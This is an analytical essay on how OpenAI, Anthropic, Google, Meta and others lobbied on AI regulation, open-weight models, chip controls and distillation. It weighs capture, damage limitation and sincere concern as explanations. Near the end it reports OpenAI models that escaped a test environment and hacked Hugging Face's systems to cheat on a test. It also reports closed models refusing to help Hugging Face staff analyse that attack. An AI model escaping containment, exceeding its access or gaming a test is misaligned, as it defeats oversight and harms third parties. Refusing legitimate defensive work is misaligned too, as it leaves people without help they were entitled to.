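Anthropic's position on SB 1047 was more complicated. On July 23, 2024, in a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support the bill as it stood but would do so if legislators made a long list of changes. The main ones would have replaced advance enforcement with what it called deterrence:

- Each developer of a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it.
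- Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.
- If a catastrophe did occur, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the company had taken reasonable care, and so whether it was liable.

Anthropic also wanted to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, the new agency that would have overseen developers. It asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, for narrower whistleblower protections, and for courts not to have the power to order a company to delete a model.

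Most of these changes would have made the law cheaper for Anthropic, as the damage-limitation explanation predicts. But a worried company could also have wanted them for the reason the letter gave. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting its safety policy, yet the company still found "many ambiguities" when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It thought a new agency with less experience would probably write the wrong rules.

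The letter contains little support for the exclusion theory, since Anthropic argued for lighter burdens on smaller companies. It warned that the new agency might harm start-ups and independent developers. It wanted the state to be able to raise the coverage threshold over time, which would have exempted more companies. It also proposed that a company adapting someone else's model should become responsible only after spending $10 million or a tenth of the original training cost, whichever was greater.

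One exception is Anthropic's request that legislators delete a section of the bill requiring uniform pricing for computing power and AI models. Uniform pricing can protect small customers from a supplier that charges them more than its favoured partners. Anthropic justified the request by saying, correctly, that the section had nothing to do with catastrophes, but the deletion would also have suited any large company that sells access to its models.

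Legislators made many of the changes and refused many others. They dropped the Frontier Model Division, for example, but moved some of its powers to another state agency. On August 21, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He also listed the remaining problems and called the burden on companies like Anthropic feasible (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei agreed with OpenAI that federal rules might be better in theory, but he drew the opposite conclusion because he doubted that Congress would act in time.

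This second letter is hard to explain as damage limitation. The governor had not yet decided, and other large developers were urging him to reject the bill. Anthropic could have joined them or kept quiet, but it instead made a costly law a little more likely. It may still have had a commercial motive. Amodei pointed out that some companies still had no safety protocol and others had been vague about theirs, and those companies would have had more work to do than Anthropic.

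Musk also supported the bill, posting in late August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. The bill would have covered his own company, xAI, if it trained a sufficiently large and expensive model. Musk had called for AI regulation for years, and he was also in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time. The post alone doesn't show which influenced him more.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, as the largest companies had wanted, but partly for a reason that few of them had given. He objected that the bill applied only to the biggest and most expensive models, a limit that spared small developers. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

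### Amodei's proposal to let the government block models

Two years later Anthropic was asking for stronger powers than SB 1047 had contained. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed regulating them somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four kinds of risk:

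- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control over AI systems;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. The proposal would not require developers to have a licence to operate. The evaluators would work for a government agency or for private organisations the government had authorised.

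Amodei said Anthropic had changed its positions because the risks had become clearer. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. He reported that under Anthropic's own voluntary policy, requirements that hardly mattered could easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. He therefore had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, and Anthropic concentrated on laws requiring companies to disclose what they were doing. He thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, had settled whether the risks were real.

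In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios judged that the CEO's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Anthropic therefore had no stricter federal bill to head off, so damage limitation doesn't explain its position. Axios also predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

That accusation is worth taking seriously, because Anthropic had already released powerful models and a testing requirement might delay competitors who were about to catch up. Anthropic also employed many people who knew how to run such tests. But the company with the most capable models is usually the first to reach a dangerous capability, so it is also the first that a regulator would want to stop. Amodei's own example of a dangerous capability came from one of Anthropic's models.

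Something like this happened on June 12, 2026, just after the essay appeared, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fudan University, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*, 2026). The government was not using the powers that Amodei had proposed, which he wanted to limit to the four risks and protect against political favouritism. The order still showed that a leading developer could hurt its own business by asking for a power to block models.

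However, it is easier for a company to support regulation in an essay than to support a law, as Altman's 2023 testimony showed. By October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that safety advocates thought was weaker than the main bill already there.

### Laws that require disclosure

The companies have been much friendlier to transparency laws. After the veto, Newsom convened academics and other experts to advise on frontier AI, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their approach. According to a press release from Wiener's office, SB 53 turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law to "establish a level playing field".

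SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents. It left out the third part of Anthropic's proposal, which tied liability for a catastrophe to the quality of the developer's framework, so in that respect the law was less strict on Anthropic than the company's own counterproposal.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) said that the requirements would formalise practices it and other frontier companies already followed, and it approved of the exemptions for smaller companies. It mainly argued that without a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure.

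This endorsement is weak evidence of motive. The law required little beyond companies' existing practice, so a company could support it because it was worried about AI, wanted to limit the damage from regulation or hoped to impose costs on careless rivals. But in the same announcement, Anthropic also asked that developers give more detail about their tests and that regulators be able to update the rules. A company that only wanted the mildest available law would have had no reason to add these requests.

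Other companies were less supportive. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a comparable European scheme. It wanted to avoid satisfying several regulators separately. Much of the industry left public opposition to its trade associations. The California State Assembly recorded that the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Assembly cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

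New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position. He worried that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical breaches could threaten smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after negotiating lower penalties and a closer match with California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic then both expressed support but said they would prefer a federal standard. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had helped pass the act.

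This sequence is what we would expect from OpenAI if it was trying to limit damage. It had already been forced to accept the Californian law, so a similar New York law added little, and a stricter one would have been worse. Anthropic followed a fairly similar path in this case. But Clark complained about the burden on small companies, which a company trying to exclude them would be unlikely to do.

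In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and complained that other parts would harm innovation.

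The duties applied whether or not a company signed, so signing was mostly a choice about how to comply and is weak evidence of enthusiasm. Meta's refusal is better evidence of reluctance, because Meta gave up an easier way to demonstrate compliance. Meta was one of the richest companies in the industry and could have afforded any paperwork the code involved.

### Audits and independent evaluations

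Disclosure laws leave a developer to judge its own work. In 2026 Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires a yearly third-party audit. Amodei lists it among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes SB 315 and the earlier California and New York laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

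The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires, so a developer with undemanding guidelines could pass it easily. Massachusetts senators proposed a harder test, in which independent evaluators would assess the models themselves at least once every 120 days, whatever the developer's guidelines said. The evaluators would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or to cause $1 billion in property damage. The state would publish the findings but could not use them to halt development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

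Anthropic called this proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI objected that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people, and it wanted other states to copy Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like an annual car inspection, while the Massachusetts reviews would be like taking apart and rebuilding the engine. Google also disagreed with Anthropic about the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

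OpenAI's objection about delay may be partly right. The state couldn't stop a release, but a developer might hold a model back until the evaluators had finished, or have its best safety researchers spend time helping them. With one review every 120 days, this could happen about three times a year.

The disagreement is informative because all three companies are frontier developers and would face much the same requirement. If evaluations gave incumbents a valuable advantage over small companies, OpenAI and Google would have wanted that advantage too, but they preferred to avoid the cost. When a stricter bill appeared, OpenAI recommended the milder law that another state had already passed, just as a company trying to limit its regulatory burden would.

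Anthropic backed the stricter bill although it could have backed the milder law. It may have expected to do better than its competitors in published evaluations, which would have helped it commercially. But it could not have controlled what the evaluators found, and customers and investors could have read any bad report.

By early December 2026, Massachusetts had not decided whether to require independent AI evaluations. The requirement appeared only in the Senate's version of a large economic development bill. The House had passed its own version 148–2 in July. Mendelsohn (2026) reported in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that negotiators from the two chambers had been trying to agree on a single text since July 30. The bill would expire if they did not finish by the end of the session on January 5, 2027. Governor Maura Healey, whose signature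 it would need, had left the AI provisions out of her original proposal.

On September 15, 2026, while the Massachusetts bill was pending, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers in Washington that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits of the largest developers. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

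This was a concession, because OpenAI would be one of the companies required to hire a licensed evaluator. But the bill would also override state laws. A company that might otherwise face different audits in Illinois, Massachusetts and perhaps a dozen other states could reasonably prefer one federal audit, even a fairly demanding one. OpenAI had been asking for federal rules to replace state ones since 2024, and by September 2026 the states had given it a stronger reason to accept federal rules that imposed duties on it.

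### The White House Accord

Two weeks after Lehane's statement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines under the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, called "nonbinding". The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

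The accord is not a restriction, but it shows that Google and Meta will accept outside auditors in some form, so they did not object to the stricter bills over auditors as such. They may have objected to penalties, or to auditors who answer to somebody else.

### How well each explanation fits

| Company | Measure | Position | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal agency to license developers of highly capable models (2023) | Proposed it | No law |
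| Microsoft | Licences for developers of highly capable models and for data centres (2023) | Proposed it | No law |
| OpenAI | "High-risk" label for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act | Opposed | The act gave these models separate duties instead |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | SB 1047, California | Opposed | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Anthropic | SB 1047, California | Sought amendments, then said the benefits likely outweighed the costs | Vetoed in September 2024 |
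| Elon Musk (xAI) | SB 1047, California | Supported | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Anthropic | SB 53, California | Endorsed | Signed in September 2025 |
| OpenAI | SB 53, California | Asked that federal or European commitments count as compliance | Signed in September 2025 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | RAISE Act, New York | Supported after negotiations had softened it | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026 |
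| Meta | EU code of practice | Refused to sign | In use by the companies that signed |
| xAI | EU code of practice | Signed only the safety and security chapter | In use by the companies that signed |
| Anthropic | SB 315, Illinois | Supported | Enacted in 2026 |
| OpenAI | SB 315, Illinois | Recommended it as the model for other states | Enacted in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Massachusetts evaluation bill | Supported | Passed by the Senate only; still in negotiation |
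| Google, OpenAI | Massachusetts evaluation bill | Opposed | Passed by the Senate only; still in negotiation |
| Anthropic | Mandatory testing and power to block models (2026) | Proposed it | No law |
| OpenAI | FRONTIER Act, federal | Supported parts, including audits | Not passed |

Profit from exclusion is the weakest explanation for the companies' positions. Only the two licensing proposals from 2023 fit it reasonably well, and neither became a bill. None of these companies backed a bill whose costs would have fallen mainly on small developers, partly because most American legislators exempted small companies from the heavier duties. But when Anthropic commented on coverage, it asked for more exemptions, and OpenAI lobbied against a broad and burdensome rule in Europe.

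Companies don't say publicly that they want to hurt their competitors, so their stated reasons for supporting or opposing a bill deserve little weight. Which bills they support and oppose is more reliable evidence of their motives, but their public positions are still an incomplete record. A company can endorse a bill in a blog post while its lobbyists or trade association work privately to weaken it.

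Damage limitation explains OpenAI's record since 2024 better than either alternative. The company opposed SB 1047, accepted the milder laws that followed, recommended Illinois's audits when Massachusetts proposed something stricter, and supported federal audits once states had begun to require their own. There is less evidence about Google, but it supports the same explanation. Meta has mostly resisted, as a company would if it expected a rule to cost it more than it would gain from the burden on others.

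Sincere concern fits Anthropic's record best, especially its support for the Massachusetts bill and its request for a government power to block models, since it could have backed something milder in both cases. Its 2024 amendments and its late support for the RAISE Act look more like ordinary corporate caution. The record also doesn't rule out that Anthropic hopes to raise costs for large rivals that spend less on safety, because it is well prepared to meet the rules it believes in. A better test would be whether Anthropic supported a rule that cost it more than OpenAI or Google, but legislators have not yet proposed one that clearly would.

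Some incumbents support restrictions, but mostly not because they profit from them. A company that profits from a rule has a reason to defend it for as long as the profits last. Anthropic's concern could last as long, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe and how much competition they can withstand, and Anthropic has already abandoned one safety pledge because its rivals hadn't made the same one. A company that supports a rule to avoid something worse has less reason to support it once that threat passes. If the Massachusetts bill expires on January 5, for example, OpenAI will have one less reason to want a federal audit law.

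## The case made by open-source developers that safety rules serve incumbents

Many open-source developers and investors suspect some of the largest AI developers of wanting safety rules that make it impractical to release open-weight models. Closed developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, so a free model of similar quality can take their customers. Judging by the bills they have supported, the largest developers have not tried to burden start-ups. But exempting small companies doesn't address that suspicion, because the free model could also come from a company as rich as Meta.

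The full argument runs as follows:

1. Many safety duties assume that a developer still controls its model after releasing it.
2. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control.
3. A duty that applies to every developer can therefore amount to a ban on open-weight models.
4. Closed developers would gain from such a ban.
5. Closed developers spread the fears that lead governments to impose the duty.

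The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed Yandle's terms in the June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen's bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and so were stirring up fear of human extinction. That month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture, and predicted that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

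David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same charge in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

### Why a neutral duty can work like a ban

A closed developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use, close accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Someone who downloads a model can run it without these controls. An open-weight developer can train a model to refuse certain requests before releasing it, but *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research showing that users can remove such safeguards quickly.

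Open-weight developers accept that they lose control. Hugging Face, which hosts open models for others to download, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories wrote that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". How much this matters depends on what the law requires:

| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
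| Publish a safety framework | Can comply | Can comply |
| Report serious incidents it discovers | Can look for them in its own records | Can comply, but relies on outsiders to learn of most incidents |
| Be able to shut down copies under its control | Can comply | Can comply, though downloaded copies keep running |
| Be able to shut down every copy | Can comply unless someone steals the weights | Can't comply |
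| Pass a safety test before release | May be able to count its filters and monitoring towards a pass | Can't rely on safeguards that users can remove |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require publication and incident reports, which an open-weight developer can manage. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a covered model down completely. Open-source developers read the early drafts as demanding a switch that would reach every downloaded copy, which nobody can build. Legislators then narrowed the requirement to training runs and models that the developer controlled. The final bill could still have held the original developer responsible for copies that other people had cheaply modified, so the amendment did not fully resolve Meta's complaint about open models.

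It is harder to tell whether mandatory testing unfairly favours closed developers. A closed developer and an open-weight developer might have equally capable models that could help someone break into a power company's network. The closed developer blocks such requests and closes the accounts of customers who keep trying, so an evaluator who tests the product as sold may pass it. The open-weight developer also trains its model to refuse, but users can remove the refusals, so a careful evaluator tests the model without them and fails it. If the closed developer's safeguards work, its model is safer to release and the different results are fair. If determined attackers can get round those safeguards, the test favours the closed developer without good reason.

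An open release is also irreversible. Under Amodei's June 2026 proposal, the government could block a model or reverse its release. A regulator who was unsure about a closed model could allow its release and withdraw it later. That option wouldn't exist for an open-weight model, so the regulator would have good reason to block it when in doubt. A law that never mentions open weights could therefore keep the most capable open models off the market, even if it didn't restrict less capable ones.

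### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

The argument was mostly hypothetical until July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Uren reports that two independent rankings placed the model second and third in the world. It was also cheap, and American companies were already turning to Chinese open-weight models to save money.

According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the model revived efforts inside the US government to stop American companies from using Chinese models. In the previous year, officials had considered four ways of doing this:

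- adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence;
- publishing a security advisory to discourage companies from using the models;
- allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using the government's powers over supply chains against the models.

A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped all four proposals, but some of them had since left. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

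The anonymous source's account is the most direct evidence that closed developers sought a ban, but it is weak because Axios did not report which laboratories were involved or whether the proposals came from the companies themselves. There is better evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted officials to worry about open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes both companies as warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight systems, although an OpenAI spokesperson also said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness".

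On July 22 the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump and other officials on behalf of nearly 200 companies, including Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. It asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, warning that a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). The association's director, Harry Godfrey, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026).

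Most of these start-ups would never have to comply with a law on frontier developers, but they feared losing a cheap input. If it lost access to Kimi K3, a company that had built a coding tool on the model would have to switch to another, perhaps one from Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell competing coding tools. This is a textbook case of raising rivals' costs, and a threshold that exempts small developers would not prevent it. The start-ups may have exaggerated, since they could also have switched to American open-weight models, but Axios judged that powerful American alternatives were limited at best.

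Two days later, larger companies published the letter that Hugging Face signed. Fortune (2026) credits Nvidia and Microsoft with leading the effort, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says Microsoft shepherded it. The first 25 signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir and Andreessen's firm. They argued that open models lower prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let outside researchers find flaws, and they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model.

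Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon and SpaceX, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

Google and OpenAI, two of the three largest closed developers, signed this letter, which is evidence that not every closed developer wants to suppress open models. But they signed only after their absence had attracted attention, and signing required them to give up little. The letter left room for legal action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which OpenAI also wanted. Google had a further reason to sign, because it rents out computing power to companies that run open models. The late signatures show that openly backing a ban had become unattractive, but they are weaker evidence of what Google and OpenAI would have preferred without public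 scrutiny.

### Anthropic's refusal to sign

Anthropic did not sign, and on July 27 it published a statement by Amodei explaining why. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, he argued, would not stop terrorists or hostile states, because the ban would be unlikely to cover them. He admitted that the ban would protect companies like his from competition, but said that this had never been his goal.

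Amodei agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes it easier to develop safeguards, or that it helps defenders more than attackers. Instead of a ban he asked for three measures:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on huge numbers of another model's outputs;
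- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Techdirt (2026), a technology policy blog, replied that Amodei opposed a ban while supporting conditions that would make good open-weight models much harder to produce. It objected most strongly to the crackdown on distillation. It said testing had legitimate purposes but could become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies could afford. It did not consider chip controls an attack on open models, because the policy predated the dispute and did not target a business model. The software developer Xe Iaso (2026) argued more bluntly, in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, that "advocating for what amounts to a ban" is advocating for a ban.

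Techdirt's point about the cost of testing is weak against Amodei's version, because he praised proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. A stronger objection is that an American testing law could stop American companies from using a Chinese model that had failed or skipped the test, but could not stop anyone else from downloading it. Such a law would have much the same effect as the ban Amodei had just rejected, protecting American developers without stopping criminals. Amodei partly conceded this when he wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part.

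In August the White House settled on a framework, not a ban, under which companies may voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly rules out being read as restricting open models once they are released. The extra work therefore falls on closed developers that agree to do it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

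According to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the government had not added Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Congress was considering narrower limits. One House bill would forbid federal agencies to buy Chinese models or software built on them, and the Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models substantially derived from Chinese ones. Under either bill, an American start-up that had modified Kimi K3 could lose its government customers.

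### Limits on chips and distillation

Chip controls and action against distillation are the clearest cases of AI developers backing limits on their rivals. An audit law that Anthropic supports would make Anthropic pay for an audit too, whereas a ban on selling advanced chips to China leaves Moonshot and Alibaba with fewer or worse chips while Anthropic can still buy them. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the ban raises the rivals' average cost and leaves the incumbent's roughly unchanged, so almost any resulting rise in the incumbent's prices or sales is profit.

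The stated purpose of the controls is to hold back Chinese developers. The dispute is over whether Anthropic supports that goal for the sake of national security, its own revenue or both.

The security argument is that, without restrictions, China could build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP warned that China was trying to embed frontier AI across its security, military and intelligence sectors. Amodei argues that more computing power generally produces more capable models and that China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so denying it American chips is the most direct remedy. This argument applies whether or not a Chinese developer publishes its weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army.

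This case does not depend on whether Anthropic is sincere. Anthropic did not create the policy, since the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, five months before the company released Claude. The original controls therefore do not meet Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, that an industry plausibly caused the policy it benefits from. Anthropic could still have influenced later decisions to tighten or relax them.

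Nvidia is also an incumbent, dominant in AI chips, and it opposes the controls because they forbid it to sell to a large market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2025 that the controls had failed and had encouraged China to develop its own chips. Nvidia also benefits from open models, which need chips wherever they run. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Hardware companies want as many models as possible, while companies that sell access to proprietary models have more to fear from free ones. Incumbents in different parts of the industry can therefore lobby on opposite sides of the same rule.

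Distillation is cheaper than training a model from scratch. A developer asks a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, faster versions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July the administration accepted ordinary distillation but condemned large, covert operations that rely on fake accounts or break American companies' terms of use. Officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model in this way.

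Amodei wants a crackdown on distillation because, he says, it lets Chinese companies partly evade the chip controls by getting better models out of the chips they have. Techdirt replied that the crackdown "adds nothing on safety", because mandatory tests would catch dangerous capabilities however a model had acquired them. This is a good reply to the worry about criminals misusing a released model, but it doesn't address the worry about a hostile government, which would not submit its secret military model to an American test.

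But Amodei himself wrote that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, not level with it or ahead. By his account, the crackdown would therefore lengthen a lead that the United States would keep anyway. A longer lead could matter for national security, because it leaves more room for mistakes, but Anthropic also sells that lead to its customers. It is hard to think of evidence that would separate the security motive from the commercial one.

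It is also unclear how much the crackdown would hold anyone back. Uren cites two sceptics, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then. Ball did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance, and Lambert thought the technique was becoming less important. If they are right, action against distillation would do less for both security and Anthropic's profits than either side assumes.

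Open-source developers worry about which models the government would treat as distilled from another company's. A company that built its model independently may struggle to prove it, because text written by other AI models is now common on the web and ends up in training data. Advocates told Axios that treating distillation as theft could restrict such models too. The effect would depend on the law's wording. A law against fake accounts and breaches of contract would not affect most open-weight developers, while a law against any model "derived" from another could apply to many of them.

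Anthropic has shown that a company can do much of this work itself. Zhou reports that in October it introduced technical defences that it says cut the model reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts. The defences cost it some revenue and may have inconvenienced legitimate customers. Anthropic asked other American companies to do the same, since distillers would otherwise move to less protected services. Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action.

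Support for these two measures is weak evidence about whether incumbents would defend restrictions on themselves. Anthropic could back chip controls for decades at almost no cost and without any added restrictions on its own models.

### Amodei and Sacks in August 2026

After Sacks repeated the capture charge on a podcast he co-hosts, Amodei, who rarely uses social media, answered on X on August 15. In the post, preserved in The Code/X Archive, he wrote that some people in Silicon Valley equate regulation with capture, while others see it as a check on corporate power, and that both views are too simple. He said Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage, citing SB 53 and SB 1047, which he said "completely exempt" companies below a certain size.

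The claim is broadly right about the state laws that Anthropic has supported, but "completely" goes too far because SB 53 still requires basic reports from a small company that trains a frontier model. The claim is wrong about the chip and distillation proposals, which would slow down Moonshot, a much smaller company than Anthropic.

Amodei also argued that, whatever the government does, AI concentrates power because of the computing it requires. He wrote that open weights only partly solve this, since somebody still has to pay for the chips to train and run the models. He favoured rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

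Sacks answered two days later with nine points. According to 高 (2026), in *分散还是集中？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he accused Amodei of attacking a position nobody held. Critics, he said, had never opposed all regulation, only an industry's use of rules to keep competitors out of its market. Sacks cited Stigler's theory of regulation and argued that it fitted Anthropic, noting that the company had hired several of the Biden administration's senior AI officials, built a large government affairs department and assembled a network of like-minded organisations.

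This evidence shows that Anthropic has the means to influence policy and uses them. Nvidia, Meta and Andreessen's firm also have the means. To establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, Sacks would also need to show that this influence had moved policy away from the public interest, and the state laws he complained about are mostly disclosure rules with lighter duties for small companies.

Sacks also made an objection that does not depend on capture. He called the kind of agency Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle licensing offices notorious for their queues, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China raced ahead. That delay would hurt Anthropic too, so it would be an odd thing for the company to seek if it only wanted profit. It could still benefit a company with the best model on the market, because challengers would have to wait for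 approval before they could compete.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, defended Amodei with the example of restaurants. San Francisco regulates them closely and still has more than 3,000. Large chains probably find it easier to comply, but the public is better off with food safety rules than without them. The example is a fair answer to the claim that regulation ends competition, but it doesn't address the open-source developers' complaint that a rule could make one way of releasing a model impossible. A requirement to recall a model after publishing it could do this to open releases, and food safety rules require nothing comparable of restaurants.

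### Motives and the reality of the risk

Anthropic does talk about danger more than its main rival. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) describes a Financial Times analysis of the two companies' public statements that year. About five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic or Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI or Altman. But if the warnings are a commercial strategy, they may have backfired. Critics blamed them for helping to provoke the government's June order cutting off foreign users from Anthropic's newest models.

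Another problem with Ng's version of the charge is that many people who warn about AI have no closed model to protect. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng in 2023 that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

The critics also have financial interests. Andreessen invests in start-ups that use or build open models, LeCun was working for a company that released them, and Nvidia sells the chips they run on. A financial interest doesn't refute either side's argument, but it is a good reason to check their claims against evidence about the models before believing them.

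That evidence is mixed. Uren cites a July 2026 report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The institute found that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier. Their safeguards are easy to remove, so a dangerous ability in a closed model could be available to anyone within a year. But when the institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities, they found them significantly weaker than those of other frontier models.

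Both sides could cite an accident in the same month. OpenAI was testing some of its models with their safeguards turned off, and the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of similar attacks soon. But when Hugging Face tried to investigate, closed models refused to analyse the attack because they could not tell its staff from criminals. The company instead ran a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days.

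Uren concluded that the danger from open models is real but that an outright ban would be a mistake. Openness may also help attackers more with some dangers and defenders more with others. The letter's signatories drew mainly on cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it quickly. Amodei's main example was biology, where he fears that someone could make a pandemic virus with widely available materials while a defence would take years. Both could be right, in which case a rule requiring models to be tested for biological risks before release would be better justified than one restricting open weights in general.

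## Industry-wide slowdowns and the charge of forming a cartel

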